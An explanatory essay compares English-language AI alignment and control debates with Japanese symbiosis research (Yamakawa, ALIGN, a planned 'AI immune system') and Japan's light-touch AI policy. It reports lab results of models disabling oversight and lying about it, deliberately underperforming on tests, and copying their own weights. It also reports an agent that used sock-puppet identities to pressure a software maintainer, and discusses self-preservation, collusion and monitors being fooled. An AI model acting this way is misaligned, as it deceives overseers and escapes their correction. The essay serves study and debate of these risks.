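# AI alignment thinking in Japan, China and Korea, and how it differs from the English-language safety debate

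## What English-language AI safety researchers mean by alignment and control

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend or value. It became a research field mainly in the United States and Britain, where from the 2000s on a small number of philosophers and computer scientists began to ask what would happen if machines grew far more capable than the people running them. Researchers and governments in Japan, China and Korea have since taken up the same question, but they have not always accepted the English-language answers. Understanding where they differ requires knowing the terms and arguments of the English-language safety debate, which here means the discussion centred on American and British institutions. Participants in that debate disagree with each other, often sharply.

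### The basic terms

Suppose an office sets up an email filter with the sole instruction to let no spam through, and the filter blocks every message. It has met its stated goal, but the office can no longer do business by email. Alignment researchers work on this gap between a stated goal and the purpose behind it, in systems where the damage could be much worse.

Control means people's ability to oversee, correct, limit or switch off an AI system, whatever its goals. The office's filter is misaligned, but the office has full control over it because anybody can open the settings and turn it off. A system could also do what people wanted even though nobody could stop it, and some Japanese researchers who write about symbiosis with AI plan for something close to that.

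The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an agreed set of definitions. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Japan and Korea, gave guidance on the report. It defines alignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Those may be the intentions, values or norms of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a ministry and a start-up could both accept the definition and want quite different systems. The glossary defines safety (a system being unlikely to cause harm) separately from security (resistance to technical interference such as cyberattacks), whereas Chinese uses the single word *anquan* for both.

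Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues also include cases where people could regain control, but only by making extreme sacrifices. They treat "passive" loss of control separately. In this kind, people hand so many decisions to AI that they stop exercising control, even though no system resists them.

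An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) describes such risks as threatening the entire future of humanity. His formal definition, in *Existential Risk*, refers instead to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under that wording, if a thriving civilisation of machines replaced humanity, it might not count as extinction, which matters when people discuss AI as a successor.

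### The classic argument

The argument that advanced AI could escape control is often traced to Bostrom, who worked at Oxford; Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. They disagree on many points, but their shared argument has four steps.

The argument for alignment starts from the observation that capable systems pursue goals. Companies want AI that gets things done in unfamiliar situations, and a system that can do this behaves as though it had a goal. Nothing guarantees that the goal is a good one. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis, meaning that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-end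 reasoning. Under this narrow definition, the thesis can hold even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would have to obey, because a machine could plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp those truths. His stock example is a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi.

Critics and defenders argue most about the second step, instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals may find much the same means useful. The pi calculator will produce more digits if it keeps running, if nobody rewrites its goal, and if it has more computers. So it has reason to avoid being switched off and to gather resources, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or any ill will towards people. Bostrom, who credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering papers on the idea, adds self-improvement and better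 technology to these useful means. A modest goal doesn't necessarily prevent such behaviour. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then, if it had no competing goal, keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. Good behaviour doesn't prove that an agent has good goals either, since the pi calculator might cooperate only for as long as cooperation yields more digits.

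Bostrom qualified this step by noting that an agent that faces rivals of similar power, or lacks easy ways to gather resources, may not find expansion worthwhile. He later made the stronger claim that instrumental convergence gives reason to think "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested this claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Convergence?*. He supposed that an agent's desires were drawn at random and asked which choices would then tend to be rational. He found a tilt towards some of the predicted behaviour, including the preservation of one's own desires, but judged it weak support at best for Bostrom's conclusion. Real systems do not get their goals at random, so the risk depends heavily on how people set those goals.

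The third step is that human values are hard to specify. Russell, who has made this the centre of his work, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that it is a mistake to give a machine any fixed objective, because people always leave something out. He proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways specification goes wrong. In one, the written goal is a poor stand-in for the real one, as with the spam filter. In the other, the written goal is fine but the system learns a different one in training. For example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent went past it to the old location.

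These three premises imply that control may fail. If a system is more capable than its overseers, has a somewhat wrong goal and would achieve less of that goal if somebody switched it off, then it has reason to work around the off switch. Yudkowsky added urgency to this argument. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine clever enough to improve itself would keep finding further improvements and soon leave human intelligence far behind. People would then have little time to notice and repair a mistake. MIRI still holds the bleakest version of the argument. Its introduction, *The problem* (2025), argues that most goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humans, so not knowing what it would do is no reason for optimism.

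### Training from human feedback, and supervising stronger models

The classic argument predates today's language models, for which developers had to find practical methods. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model fresh from its initial training can continue a text but is not reliably helpful. Developers have it produce several answers to the same request, and people mark which they prefer. The developers then train a second model to predict these preferences, and use its scores to repeatedly adjust the first model towards answers that people would rate highly. The weakness is that people may rate a wrong answer highly. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback of this kind made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*,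 reported that the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made the same complaint in November 2026, saying that a system that produces answers people like may still not be pursuing the goals those people intended.

Human feedback also depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which gets harder as models improve. Hinton compared the situation to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult. Research on scalable oversight tries to solve this problem, usually by having some AI systems help to oversee others. A person who cannot check a long computer program may still be able to judge a specific fault that a second model has pointed out, but somebody then has to trust the second model. Related research on weak-to-strong generalization examines how much a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor. In 2023, OpenAI researchers trained GPT-4 on answers from a model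 of roughly GPT-2's ability, which stood in for the human supervisor. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model but did worse than when it was trained on correct answers. The result is mildly encouraging, but the researchers had correct answers to check against, and nobody would have those for a superintelligence. In both lines of work, researchers assume that people set the standard and the machine adjusts to it, an assumption that some Asian authors reject.

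### The evidence on loss of control

How much of this has happened? Bengio and colleagues, writing in February 2026, broke loss of control into three conditions. AI systems would need the capability to undermine human control, a propensity to use it that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity, for example access to cloud computing or permission to run code. On the first two they reported laboratory results:

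- Told to achieve a goal "at all costs", models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done.
- Models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.
- One model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a new server.

They judged these to be early signs, well below the level at which people would lose control. The behaviour was rudimentary, and models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They also reported that experts disagree widely. Some find human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem.

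Part of that assessment is now out of date. In July 2026, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a real software project while attempting a challenge set by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. When the project's human maintainer stood in the way, the agent used false identities, the "sock puppets" of Field's title, to pressure the maintainer. The institute (October 2026) reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no harm resulted. Anthropic (October 2026) noted in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, so these were not the conditions of an ordinary product, and the incident was far from a takeover. But the agent did deceive a real person outside a simulation while pursuing an assigned task, which is the pattern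 predicted in the second step of the classic argument.

### A divided debate

Paul Christiano used that incident as an example in Toronto in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Hinton hosts. Christiano helped invent training from human feedback at OpenAI, later led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now heads the Alignment Research Center. He opened by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and that a person trying to stop them would do about as well as one trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the three-year risk at roughly 50% if development goes on as fast as possible. A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was nearer 10%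 than 1%, and that the chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course was perhaps one in three. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. These are one expert's judgements, and he admits that the size of the risk is hard to state.

In the same week, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out a rival view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace at which society transforms will depend more on the speed of human and organisational change than on capability. A drug that AI discovers in a day still has to go through years of clinical trials. They want many defences against AI risk, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected. In their view, AI executives who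 promise a century of progress in a few years and critics who want to slow the technology down both wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove the bottlenecks. They also doubt that AI is about to automate AI research. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

The two sides are partly discussing different cases. Clinical trials slow down a company that obeys the law. It's less clear that they, or most other institutional bottlenecks, would slow a system that was already deceiving its overseers, which is the case Christiano has in mind. But his short timetable depends on AI soon getting much better at work that nobody can easily grade, and that is where Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap.

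Other dissenters object to this whole view of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compared AI to electricity and the internet and criticised both utopians and pessimists for treating it like a separate species. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), also published by the institute, traced talk of superintelligence to the science fiction of the 1990s and called it a scandal that such talk has survived. Contrasting "Western" fear of AI with "Eastern" acceptance leaves out these critics.

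### What is compared

The comparison with Japan, China and Korea treats ideas, institutions and influence on policy separately, because a striking idea may have no institution behind it and no effect on any government. For each Asian position, it covers what its holders believe, which organisations fund or adopt the work, and whether any of it has reached a law, a standard or a ministry's plans. In the English-language debate, the links between ideas, institutions and policy are fairly easy to trace. Christiano, for example, worked on a training method at a company, then ran safety work for the US government, and recently joined OpenAI's board.

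## Japanese researchers who plan for AI that humans cannot control

Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, accepts most of the classic argument about loss of control. He thinks superintelligence will probably arrive, that it will try to preserve itself, and that people will not be able to control it as they wish. Others who believe this usually call for better control methods or a halt to AI development. Yamakawa wants researchers to prepare in case neither comes in time, by working out how people could survive, and perhaps live well, alongside machines that don't have to obey them. He calls this goal symbiosis (*kyōsei*), in which humans and AI live together and benefit each other.

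### From brain-like AI to a society of machines

Yamakawa worked on AI before he turned to safety. He wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning because he wondered how people form their values, and he later ran an AI laboratory for the internet company Dwango. In 2015 he helped found the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that promotes the development of general AI, meaning AI that can solve problems its designers did not foresee. Its approach is to connect machine-learning modules in a structure loosely based on the brain's, without copying every neuron.

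In a 2017 Future of Life Institute interview (*Full Transcript*), Yamakawa gave two reasons why this route might be safer. A machine that thinks somewhat like people would be easier to talk to and more likely to share their values. And if many researchers built it in the open, no one could easily claim it as their own. The initiative already envisioned a world in which AI "exists in harmony with humanity".

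He had also sketched a future society in July 2015, an "ecosystem of shared intelligent agents" in which augmented humans and public AIs would live under the care of a superintelligence. Nobody would understand the whole of it, but people would still control its basic direction. In 2017 he suggested a network kill switch for AI that runs in the cloud. At this point he expected people to keep some control, and he most feared what they would do with their own technology. People who have only bamboo spears and a wide field to fight in can't wipe each other out. Technology gives them bombs and puts them all in a small room, and AI increases the number of people, and perhaps machines, that could set one off.

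In *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo (2023) proposed transferring technological rule to a society of digital life forms, which they thought could solve the problems that keep humans from managing such technology. Their stated aim, given in the subtitle, was to make life eternal, which is not the same as keeping humanity alive. Bostrom's formal definition of existential risk allows for such a successor.

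Yamakawa's later work gives humans a larger role. In *超知能と人類の架け橋としてのヒト脳型AI* ("Human-brain-like AI as a bridge between superintelligence and humanity"), Yamakawa (2024) objected that alignment research treats superintelligence as a mere tool. He argued that if an AI reacts to its situation with something like pain or discomfort, moral consistency requires people to recognise it as a new species with its own sovereignty and dignity. He proposed "mutual alignment", in which humans and superintelligences adjust to each other, with the brain-like AI of his earlier work now serving as a go-between. People could interpret this AI because its computations correspond to brain activity, and it could think almost as fast as a superintelligence. It would explain humans to the superintelligences, report back on their discussions, and argue for humanity's continued existence. He also listed the role of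 successor, in which people accept and support brain-like superintelligences as their descendants.

### Post-Singularity Symbiosis

Yamakawa is a director of the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit for researchers and practitioners. Its co-founder Ryota Kanai heads Araya, a company that had organised a first alignment conference in Tokyo with the British start-up Conjecture. The two companies wrote in their announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, that they wanted to explain the control problem to Japanese researchers and show Western researchers "a different set of AI safety thoughts from Japan".

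The best-known of these ideas is now Post-Singularity Symbiosis, which Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto proposed as a new research field in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research* (2024). The singularity is the hypothetical moment when machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. The field would study how people could adapt and survive afterwards, in a world where a lasting superintelligence has the dominant influence.

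Yamakawa's *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches* (2024), an English version under his name alone, sets out three premises. The first, "superintelligence arrival realism", is that a superintelligence beyond human control will very probably emerge, because the technology keeps advancing and is difficult to stop. The second, "superintelligence-centered long-termism", is that any superintelligence that lasts will be motivated to preserve its software and the hardware it runs on. He bases this on instrumental convergence as Omohundro and Bostrom described it, so the premise is only as strong as their argument. The third, "conditional preservation of human values", is that people should keep their present values as far as the other two premises allow. This is more a decision than a prediction, and in making it he accepts that some of those values may have to be given up.

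Yamakawa does not claim to know that control will fail. He grants that superintelligence could take more than a century, that humanity could decide to stop building it, or that somebody could find a revolutionary way to control it. In those cases, nobody may need the field's results, but he still wants the research done as "humanity's last bastion of survival". The best argument for his programme is that it works like insurance. Somebody who put the chance of losing control at only one in ten could still want a few people to study what to do if it happened.

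In the first of the field's three research areas, researchers would analyse the motives and decisions of superintelligence and the kind of society that many such systems might form. One theme is the value of humans to these systems. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, first learned from records of human games, and a society of AIs might similarly draw on human culture when it builds its own ethics. Yamakawa also wants researchers to estimate at what stage humans would stop being necessary.

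In the second area, people would try to guide a superintelligence towards treating them well. The brain-like interpreter is part of this area. People might also build weapons against a superintelligence, such as switches that trigger electromagnetic pulses worldwide, or bluff about having kill switches, though this fits poorly with the word "symbiosis". Yamakawa warns that such measures could destroy trust between people and the superintelligence.

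The third area is strengthening humanity, and its most concrete product so far is a draft of ten "principles of human survival". Some are predictable, such as respect for diversity and a long-term perspective. Others are more startling because they require people to redefine and protect human dignity and basic rights, and to pass on their culture to the next generation, "even under the control of AI". The principles also include keeping society decentralised so that no single AI dominates it.

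### The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto

A year later, Yamakawa turned from survival to a more hopeful possibility. *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"* (Yamakawa, 2025) introduced a "Benevolent Convergence Hypothesis", which holds that advanced AI may come to have benevolent values under certain conditions. Yamakawa reasons that if benevolence were impossible, nothing people did would help, so they may as well act as if it is possible and try to make it more likely. This argument gives people a reason to try, but it doesn't show that AI will be benevolent. His plan still includes control measures, namely alignment and several layers of monitoring.

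On 13 June 2025, Yamakawa presented the one-sentence *Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* at the Interop Tokyo trade fair. Its signatories declare their belief that "humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future" is for diverse intelligences, including people and AIs, to "live in symbiosis and flourish together" while protecting each other's well-being and averting catastrophes. In the announcement, Yamakawa contrasted this with AI safety in the West, where talk of "guardrails" and "alignment" dominates. He called these unilateral control measures and argued that they may lose their effect as AI becomes more general and autonomous. He also wrote of coexistence on equal terms. A reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would itself require solving alignment. A defender of the manifesto replied that the relationship need not be equal and that the text implies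 spending more on alignment.

The first signatories included the neural network mathematician Shunichi Amari, the roboticist Tadahiro Taniguchi, the phenomenologist Shigeru Taguchi, a manga artist and a science fiction writer. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville also signed. He is known for arguing that sufficiently complex AI is impossible to explain, predict or control, so he could endorse the manifesto without being optimistic about guardrails. In *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* (July 2025), Yamakawa counted nearly 200 signatories.

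Another early signatory, the AI researcher Hitoshi Matsubara, said he had agreed "almost reflexively" because he grew up with the robot hero Astro Boy. In the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, his example of symbiosis is shogi, or Japanese chess. When computers began to rival human players, researchers received threats. Now the machines win easily, professionals train with them, and the champion Sota Fujii has made the game more popular than ever. Matsubara concluded that an AI can be a tool and a partner at once. But a shogi program is fully under its owner's control, so the example has little bearing on Yamakawa's case. Participants at the same event gave several reasons why support was growing slowly. One was that symbiosis seems unrealistic to anyone who expects AI to overtake humans very quickly. They added that employees of AI companies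 might agree in private, but their employers officially describe AI as a tool.

Yamakawa and his co-authors called Post-Singularity Symbiosis "ideology-independent", with human survival as its universal goal. In the English version, Yamakawa added that his Japanese culture has undoubtedly influenced the concept and may have biased it. By the time of the manifesto, he was using that influence to promote the concept. The announcement appeals to a Japanese tradition of welcoming non-human beings, such as robots, as companions. Participants in the first dialogue compared a society of many AIs to the "eight million gods" of Shinto. Shoka Kadoi, who takes part in ALIGN's discussions, also traced the question of how humans and general AI can prosper together to an animistic and polytheistic background.

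In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Yamakawa listed Japan's tradition of friendly fictional robots among the reasons why the country is passive in discussions of existential risk, because people who grow up with such robots may underestimate the danger. The premises of his own argument come largely from Bostrom and Omohundro, and the argument doesn't depend on whether the Japanese public feels differently about robots.

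On 1 January 2026, ALIGN set up an Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, which gave the movement a formal organization. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, Yamakawa (2026) presented the chapter as a continuation of his earlier proposals. He chairs a council that includes a legal philosopher, a computational neuroscientist, a sociologist of risk and several entrepreneurs.

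### An immune system, a treaty and a handover

The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's main engineering project is an "AI immune system". The human body can fight a virus it has never encountered because it recognises the virus as foreign. The chapter's *AI Immune System (AIS)* describes a network that would protect society in a similar way, with AI systems monitoring each other and neutralising dangerous behaviour within 15 to 30 seconds.

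The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *Why We Need an AI Immune System Now* argues that people react too slowly to contain errors in AI systems. It says an error can spread through 50 or more systems in tens of seconds, while people notice after ten minutes and act after thirty. Its real-world example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Tens of thousands of agents joined within a week, and the operators could not keep up with the attacks and manipulation that followed. The chapter also argues that standards set by humans no longer work well as a check, because models can recognise tests and game them.

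If two agents that assess insurance claims began to inflate payouts and share the gains, a sensor in the planned system would detect the unusual behaviour and alert a local guardian, which could isolate the agents or cut their computing resources. Harder cases would go to a regional hub, where thousands of monitoring systems would vote within one to three seconds, even if some of them were compromised. A global layer would collect the patterns and update the rules. The chapter has chosen this insurance setting for its first test, in which contestants search conversations between agents for collusion, at first in plain language and then in code. The test covers only the sensors, and humans define what counts as misconduct. The rest of the system is still unproven, and its response times are design figures.

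The chapter accepts Yampolskiy's conclusion that humans cannot control sufficiently advanced AI, but says his proofs assume a human monitor, whereas an AI monitor would be faster and could understand more. A clever system might fool one monitor, but fooling every monitor in a group at once would become exponentially harder as the group grew. This assumes that the monitors make independent mistakes, which they would not if they shared a blind spot, as copies of one model might, or if they colluded.

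If AI systems do the monitoring, someone still has to decide what they should treat as deviant. In the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, the entrepreneur Kazuya Saginawa raised this problem with Yamakawa, who answered that disagreements about facts should shrink as evidence accumulates, but disagreements about values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. He hopes to get such rules from a companion project. *Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa, Rzepka and colleagues, 2025) proposes studying how ethical norms could arise from interaction among AIs and humans instead of coming from humans alone.

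They borrow a concept from evolutionary game theory, the evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is stable in this sense if, when nearly everyone in a population follows it, the few who behave differently do worse, so their behaviour doesn't spread. The researchers want to find the conditions under which norms that favour symbiosis are stable in this way. People would begin by teaching AIs human values with ordinary alignment methods, but would explain their reasons and treat errors as occasions for dialogue. Later the influence would be mutual, with AIs pointing out ethical inconsistencies in human society. They argue that such norms could last because every AI, whatever its goals, has an interest in a stable society and its own survival. This may explain why AIs would keep the peace with each other, but not how they would treat humans. Yamakawa and his co-authors acknowledge this gap,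 writing that convergence on the right ethics "is not inevitable; it is a hope".

A "mutual benefit treaty" would link the parts of the plan. Yamakawa describes it as an international framework for joint defence, under which humans and AIs would run these systems worldwide. The immune system's designers would also encode international agreements in software that flags violations automatically. In return, friendly AIs could help people with the danger that worried Yamakawa in 2017 by managing nuclear weapons and other catastrophic technologies. The benefit to the AIs is less clear. When asked about it, Yamakawa answered that biological societies have built up robustness and redundancy over a very long time, and that AIs could learn from this.

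The plan also includes a gradual transfer of power. Decentralised groups of people whom the AIs trust would help to lead society from human-led governance, through a collaborative stage, to AI-led governance. The immune system has its own timetable:

| Period | Who decides |
| --- | --- |
| 2026–2027 | AI detects problems and recommends responses; humans decide |
| 2027–2032 | AI handles known threats; humans stay involved in new kinds of case |
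| 2032–2035 | AI works almost entirely on its own, and also watches for catastrophic acts by humans |

The last stage is close to what Bengio and colleagues call "passive" loss of control. Yamakawa's circle plans for it because its members think an orderly handover to AIs that have reasons to cooperate is safer than a sudden one.

### Many AIs or one

Mutual monitoring requires many AIs, none of them able to overpower the rest. ALIGN's chair, Koichi Takahashi, examined whether such a world is likely in a 2018 paper, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (English translation, Takahashi 2023). The paper distinguishes four futures, the first two of which come from Bostrom. In the singleton scenario, one superintelligence keeps improving itself until it can effectively counter every move its opponents could make. In the multipolar scenario, such dominance remains technically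 possible, but treaties or rivalry between the powers prevent it.

In the ecosystem scenario, which took shape in Japan, improvement instead hits limits before any AI can dominate. Many autonomous agents then depend on each other, and people depend on them. Because of this dependence, nobody can switch off the whole system, just as nobody can switch off the internet or the power grid. In Takahashi's fourth future, the upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to act without human instructions, an assumption that today's AI agents have made hard to defend.

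Takahashi's reasons for taking the ecosystem seriously are mostly physical and mathematical. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3×10⁻²¹ joules. The brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on roughly 10 watts, so a machine that matches it is physically possible. But an ordinary digital computer would need a great deal of energy to go far beyond it. An agent spread over a large area also reacts more slowly, because signals cannot travel faster than light and distant copies need time to agree.

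To dominate its rivals, an agent must also predict what they will do, and the work this takes often grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each additional variable doubles the work, doubling the agent's computing power lets it handle just one more. A slight lead in intelligence therefore helps little, and an agent would need an overwhelming one to be safe from the others. But Takahashi does not rule out a singleton. An agent that gained a large temporary advantage by chance might make it permanent before anyone caught up.

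Misaki Inoue, an independent researcher, compares the first three scenarios as forms of government in *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence* (2026). Inoue classifies them as Aristotle did, by whether one, few or many rule and whether they do so for the common good. A singleton could be a philosopher king or a tyrant, and competing powers would most likely form an oligarchy. An ecosystem could become a balanced constitutional order, or mob rule if short-term opportunism, exhausted resources or spreading failures broke it down. Inoue considers the ecosystem the most promising of the three because members who depend on each other must compromise. This helps people only if the AIs also depend on them, but in Takahashi's comparison with the power grid, people depend on the AIs.

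### What other ALIGN researchers work on

Symbiosis is one of several interests at ALIGN. In *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan*, Takahashi (2024) counted aligning today's models and controlling more capable future ones as part of the field, alongside a "harmonious society" of people and many AIs. ALIGN's members ran study groups on governance and on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model). Yusuke Hayashi, who co-wrote Post-Singularity Symbiosis, worked on a way to detect when a language model learns a structure in its data during training. Kanai and Ippei Fujisawa worked on a theory of consciousness. Much of this work resembles safety research in London or Berkeley.

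Some of the theoretical work gives more reason for pessimism. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, so they worked with Self-AIXI, a version that learns. They connected it to empowerment, a measure of how many distinguishable futures an agent can bring about through its own actions. For example, a person in a corridor with ten open doors has more empowerment than a person in a locked cell.

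In Hayashi and Takahashi's central equation, an agent's approximate empowerment equals its true empowerment, the most information its actions could carry about what happens next, minus the gap between its current behaviour and optimal behaviour. As the agent learns, the gap shrinks to zero and the approximation reaches its maximum. They conclude that an ideal agent seeks power out of something like curiosity as well as for reward. This would add a second route to power-seeking to the classic argument, one that doesn't depend on how useful power is for a final goal.

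The equation shows that closing the gap makes the approximation accurate, but not that the agent will move to places where it has more options. For that step they rely on the informal argument that reward is often found in such places, and they ran no experiments. At the second dialogue, Hayashi went further, saying that such an AI would depart from human instructions and pursue its own objectives, and that this made symbiosis and an immune system indispensable.

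Hayashi's other main interest is collective predictive coding, a theory of how individuals with different experiences come to share meanings by communicating. He suggested that if people can't physically shut down a group of AIs, they might still change its beliefs with words, much as an election campaign does. In *Symbiotic Alignment via Collective Predictive Coding* (2026), researchers at Kyoto University, ALIGN and elsewhere apply the same theory to today's social media, without assuming a superintelligence. They are concerned about political polarisation, which algorithms worsen by maximising each user's engagement. They propose a symbiosis in which AI and people adapt to each other, and they describe pluralism mathematically as a stable distribution of beliefs with several peaks, so that a society can hold together without everybody agreeing.

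Some researchers want to define "symbiosis" (共生) more precisely because the word is now used so loosely. Hiro Hamada (2026), in *共生概念の整理と AIアライメントの構想* ("Sorting out concepts of symbiosis and a vision for AI alignment"), separated the biological meaning from coexistence between human cultures and from a healthy relationship between people and their tools. He pointed out that biological symbiosis shades into parasitism, and that partners keep it stable by detecting and punishing cheats. In this biological sense, living together with AI would still require some power to punish it.

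In their work on machine ethics, Yamakawa and his co-authors describe a choice between symbiosis and control, and call continued control of superintelligence infeasible. An older approach specifies ethical rules for machines in advance and verifies them. Researchers discussed both approaches at a workshop in Singapore in January 2026, and the organisers call them complementary in the *Report on the First International Workshop on Emergent Machine Ethics* (2026).

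These views are not a Japanese consensus. Yamakawa published the manifesto under his own name, and his chapter is still seeking research funding and policy partners. *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* lists ALIGN alongside a government institute, an independent technical laboratory and other groups. When Takahashi introduced ALIGN to an international audience in June 2024, he said Japan had paid relatively little attention to AI's long-term risks and had concentrated on immediate ones, such as copyright, privacy and fake news.

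## How the Japanese government approaches AI safety, and who advises it

The Japanese government worries that Japan uses too little AI. In its draft *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the second edition of the national strategy, the Cabinet Office repeats its aim of making Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". It hopes that AI will make up for a shrinking population and help end years of stagnant wages. The strategy addresses safety under the term "trustworthy AI". Officials assume that people will keep making the important decisions, whereas Yamakawa and his colleagues assume that a superintelligence will probably escape human control.

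### The case for light rules

In March 2019 the government adopted principles for a "human-centred" AI society that respects individual dignity. Ministries then issued voluntary guidance for companies. A policy timeline from CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, lists guidelines on using AI from the communications ministry in 2019, guidelines on governance from the economy ministry in 2022, and a joint set for businesses in 2024.

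In 2024 some lawmakers in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposed going beyond guidance with a law that would let the government designate the developers of the most powerful models, require them to put safety measures in place and report on them, and penalise those that didn't. They feared that in an emergency a developer would respond first to American and European regulators, who had legal powers, and that Japan would find out late what was happening.

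The government's expert advisers wanted legal rules to cover only matters on which companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, Jiji Press (2024) reported in *AI事業者協力へ法整備* ("Legislation to secure AI companies' cooperation"). They thought too much regulation might hold back innovation. In their own summary, these advisers, the AI Strategy Council and its study group, recommended combining international principles with the existing laws for each industry. They also noted that many people in Japan were anxious about AI and that the country lagged in developing and using it. The Cabinet Office's page on the law that followed, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (the AI Promotion Act), gives the same two reasons for legislating.

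Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. It provides for a Basic Plan and for a headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet, to oversee AI policy. Under Article 16 the government can gather information, look into cases where AI has infringed people's rights, and then give companies guidance or advice. A company that ignores the advice faces no penalty.

Officials call their approach "agile governance", meaning they try a measure, watch the results and revise it. That makes sense while nobody knows which rules will work. A duty written for chatbots, for example, might not suit agents that act on their own. But the LDP lawmakers had spotted a real weakness. In November 2026 a government working group acknowledged that some companies, which it didn't name, had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported in *AI法見直しの骨子案*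 ("Draft outline for the review of the AI Act").

### The advisers

Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired both the council and its study group. *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), the Cabinet Office's minutes of a joint meeting, lists company executives, lawyers, academics and a consumer adviser among the other members. Matsuo also co-wrote Yamakawa's 2023 paper on transferring technological rule to digital life forms. ALIGN's chair, Takahashi, served as an expert when the communications ministry drafted guidelines for AI research in 2017. The symbiosis researchers have therefore had some access to policymakers, so a lack of contact can't fully explain why official policy looks so different from their proposals.

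The LDP also took advice from abroad for its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) ("AI White Paper 2.0"). Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told a party committee that the changes so far are only the prologue to an enormous transformation of human society. The committee concluded that Japan should become an "AI-driven state" and redesign its industry, administration and daily life around AI as quickly, widely and safely as it could. Many people in the English-language debate would instead take Legg's prediction as a reason to slow down.

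### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan also promotes voluntary rules abroad. It launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when it chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. That December, the G7 leaders approved guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Other governments can join a Friends Group, which had grown to 56 countries and regions by April 2026.

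Developers can report how they follow the code by answering a questionnaire from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The questions cover how they identify and manage risks, protect their models, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers, so outsiders can compare companies' stated practices, but a developer that reports weak safeguards faces no sanction.

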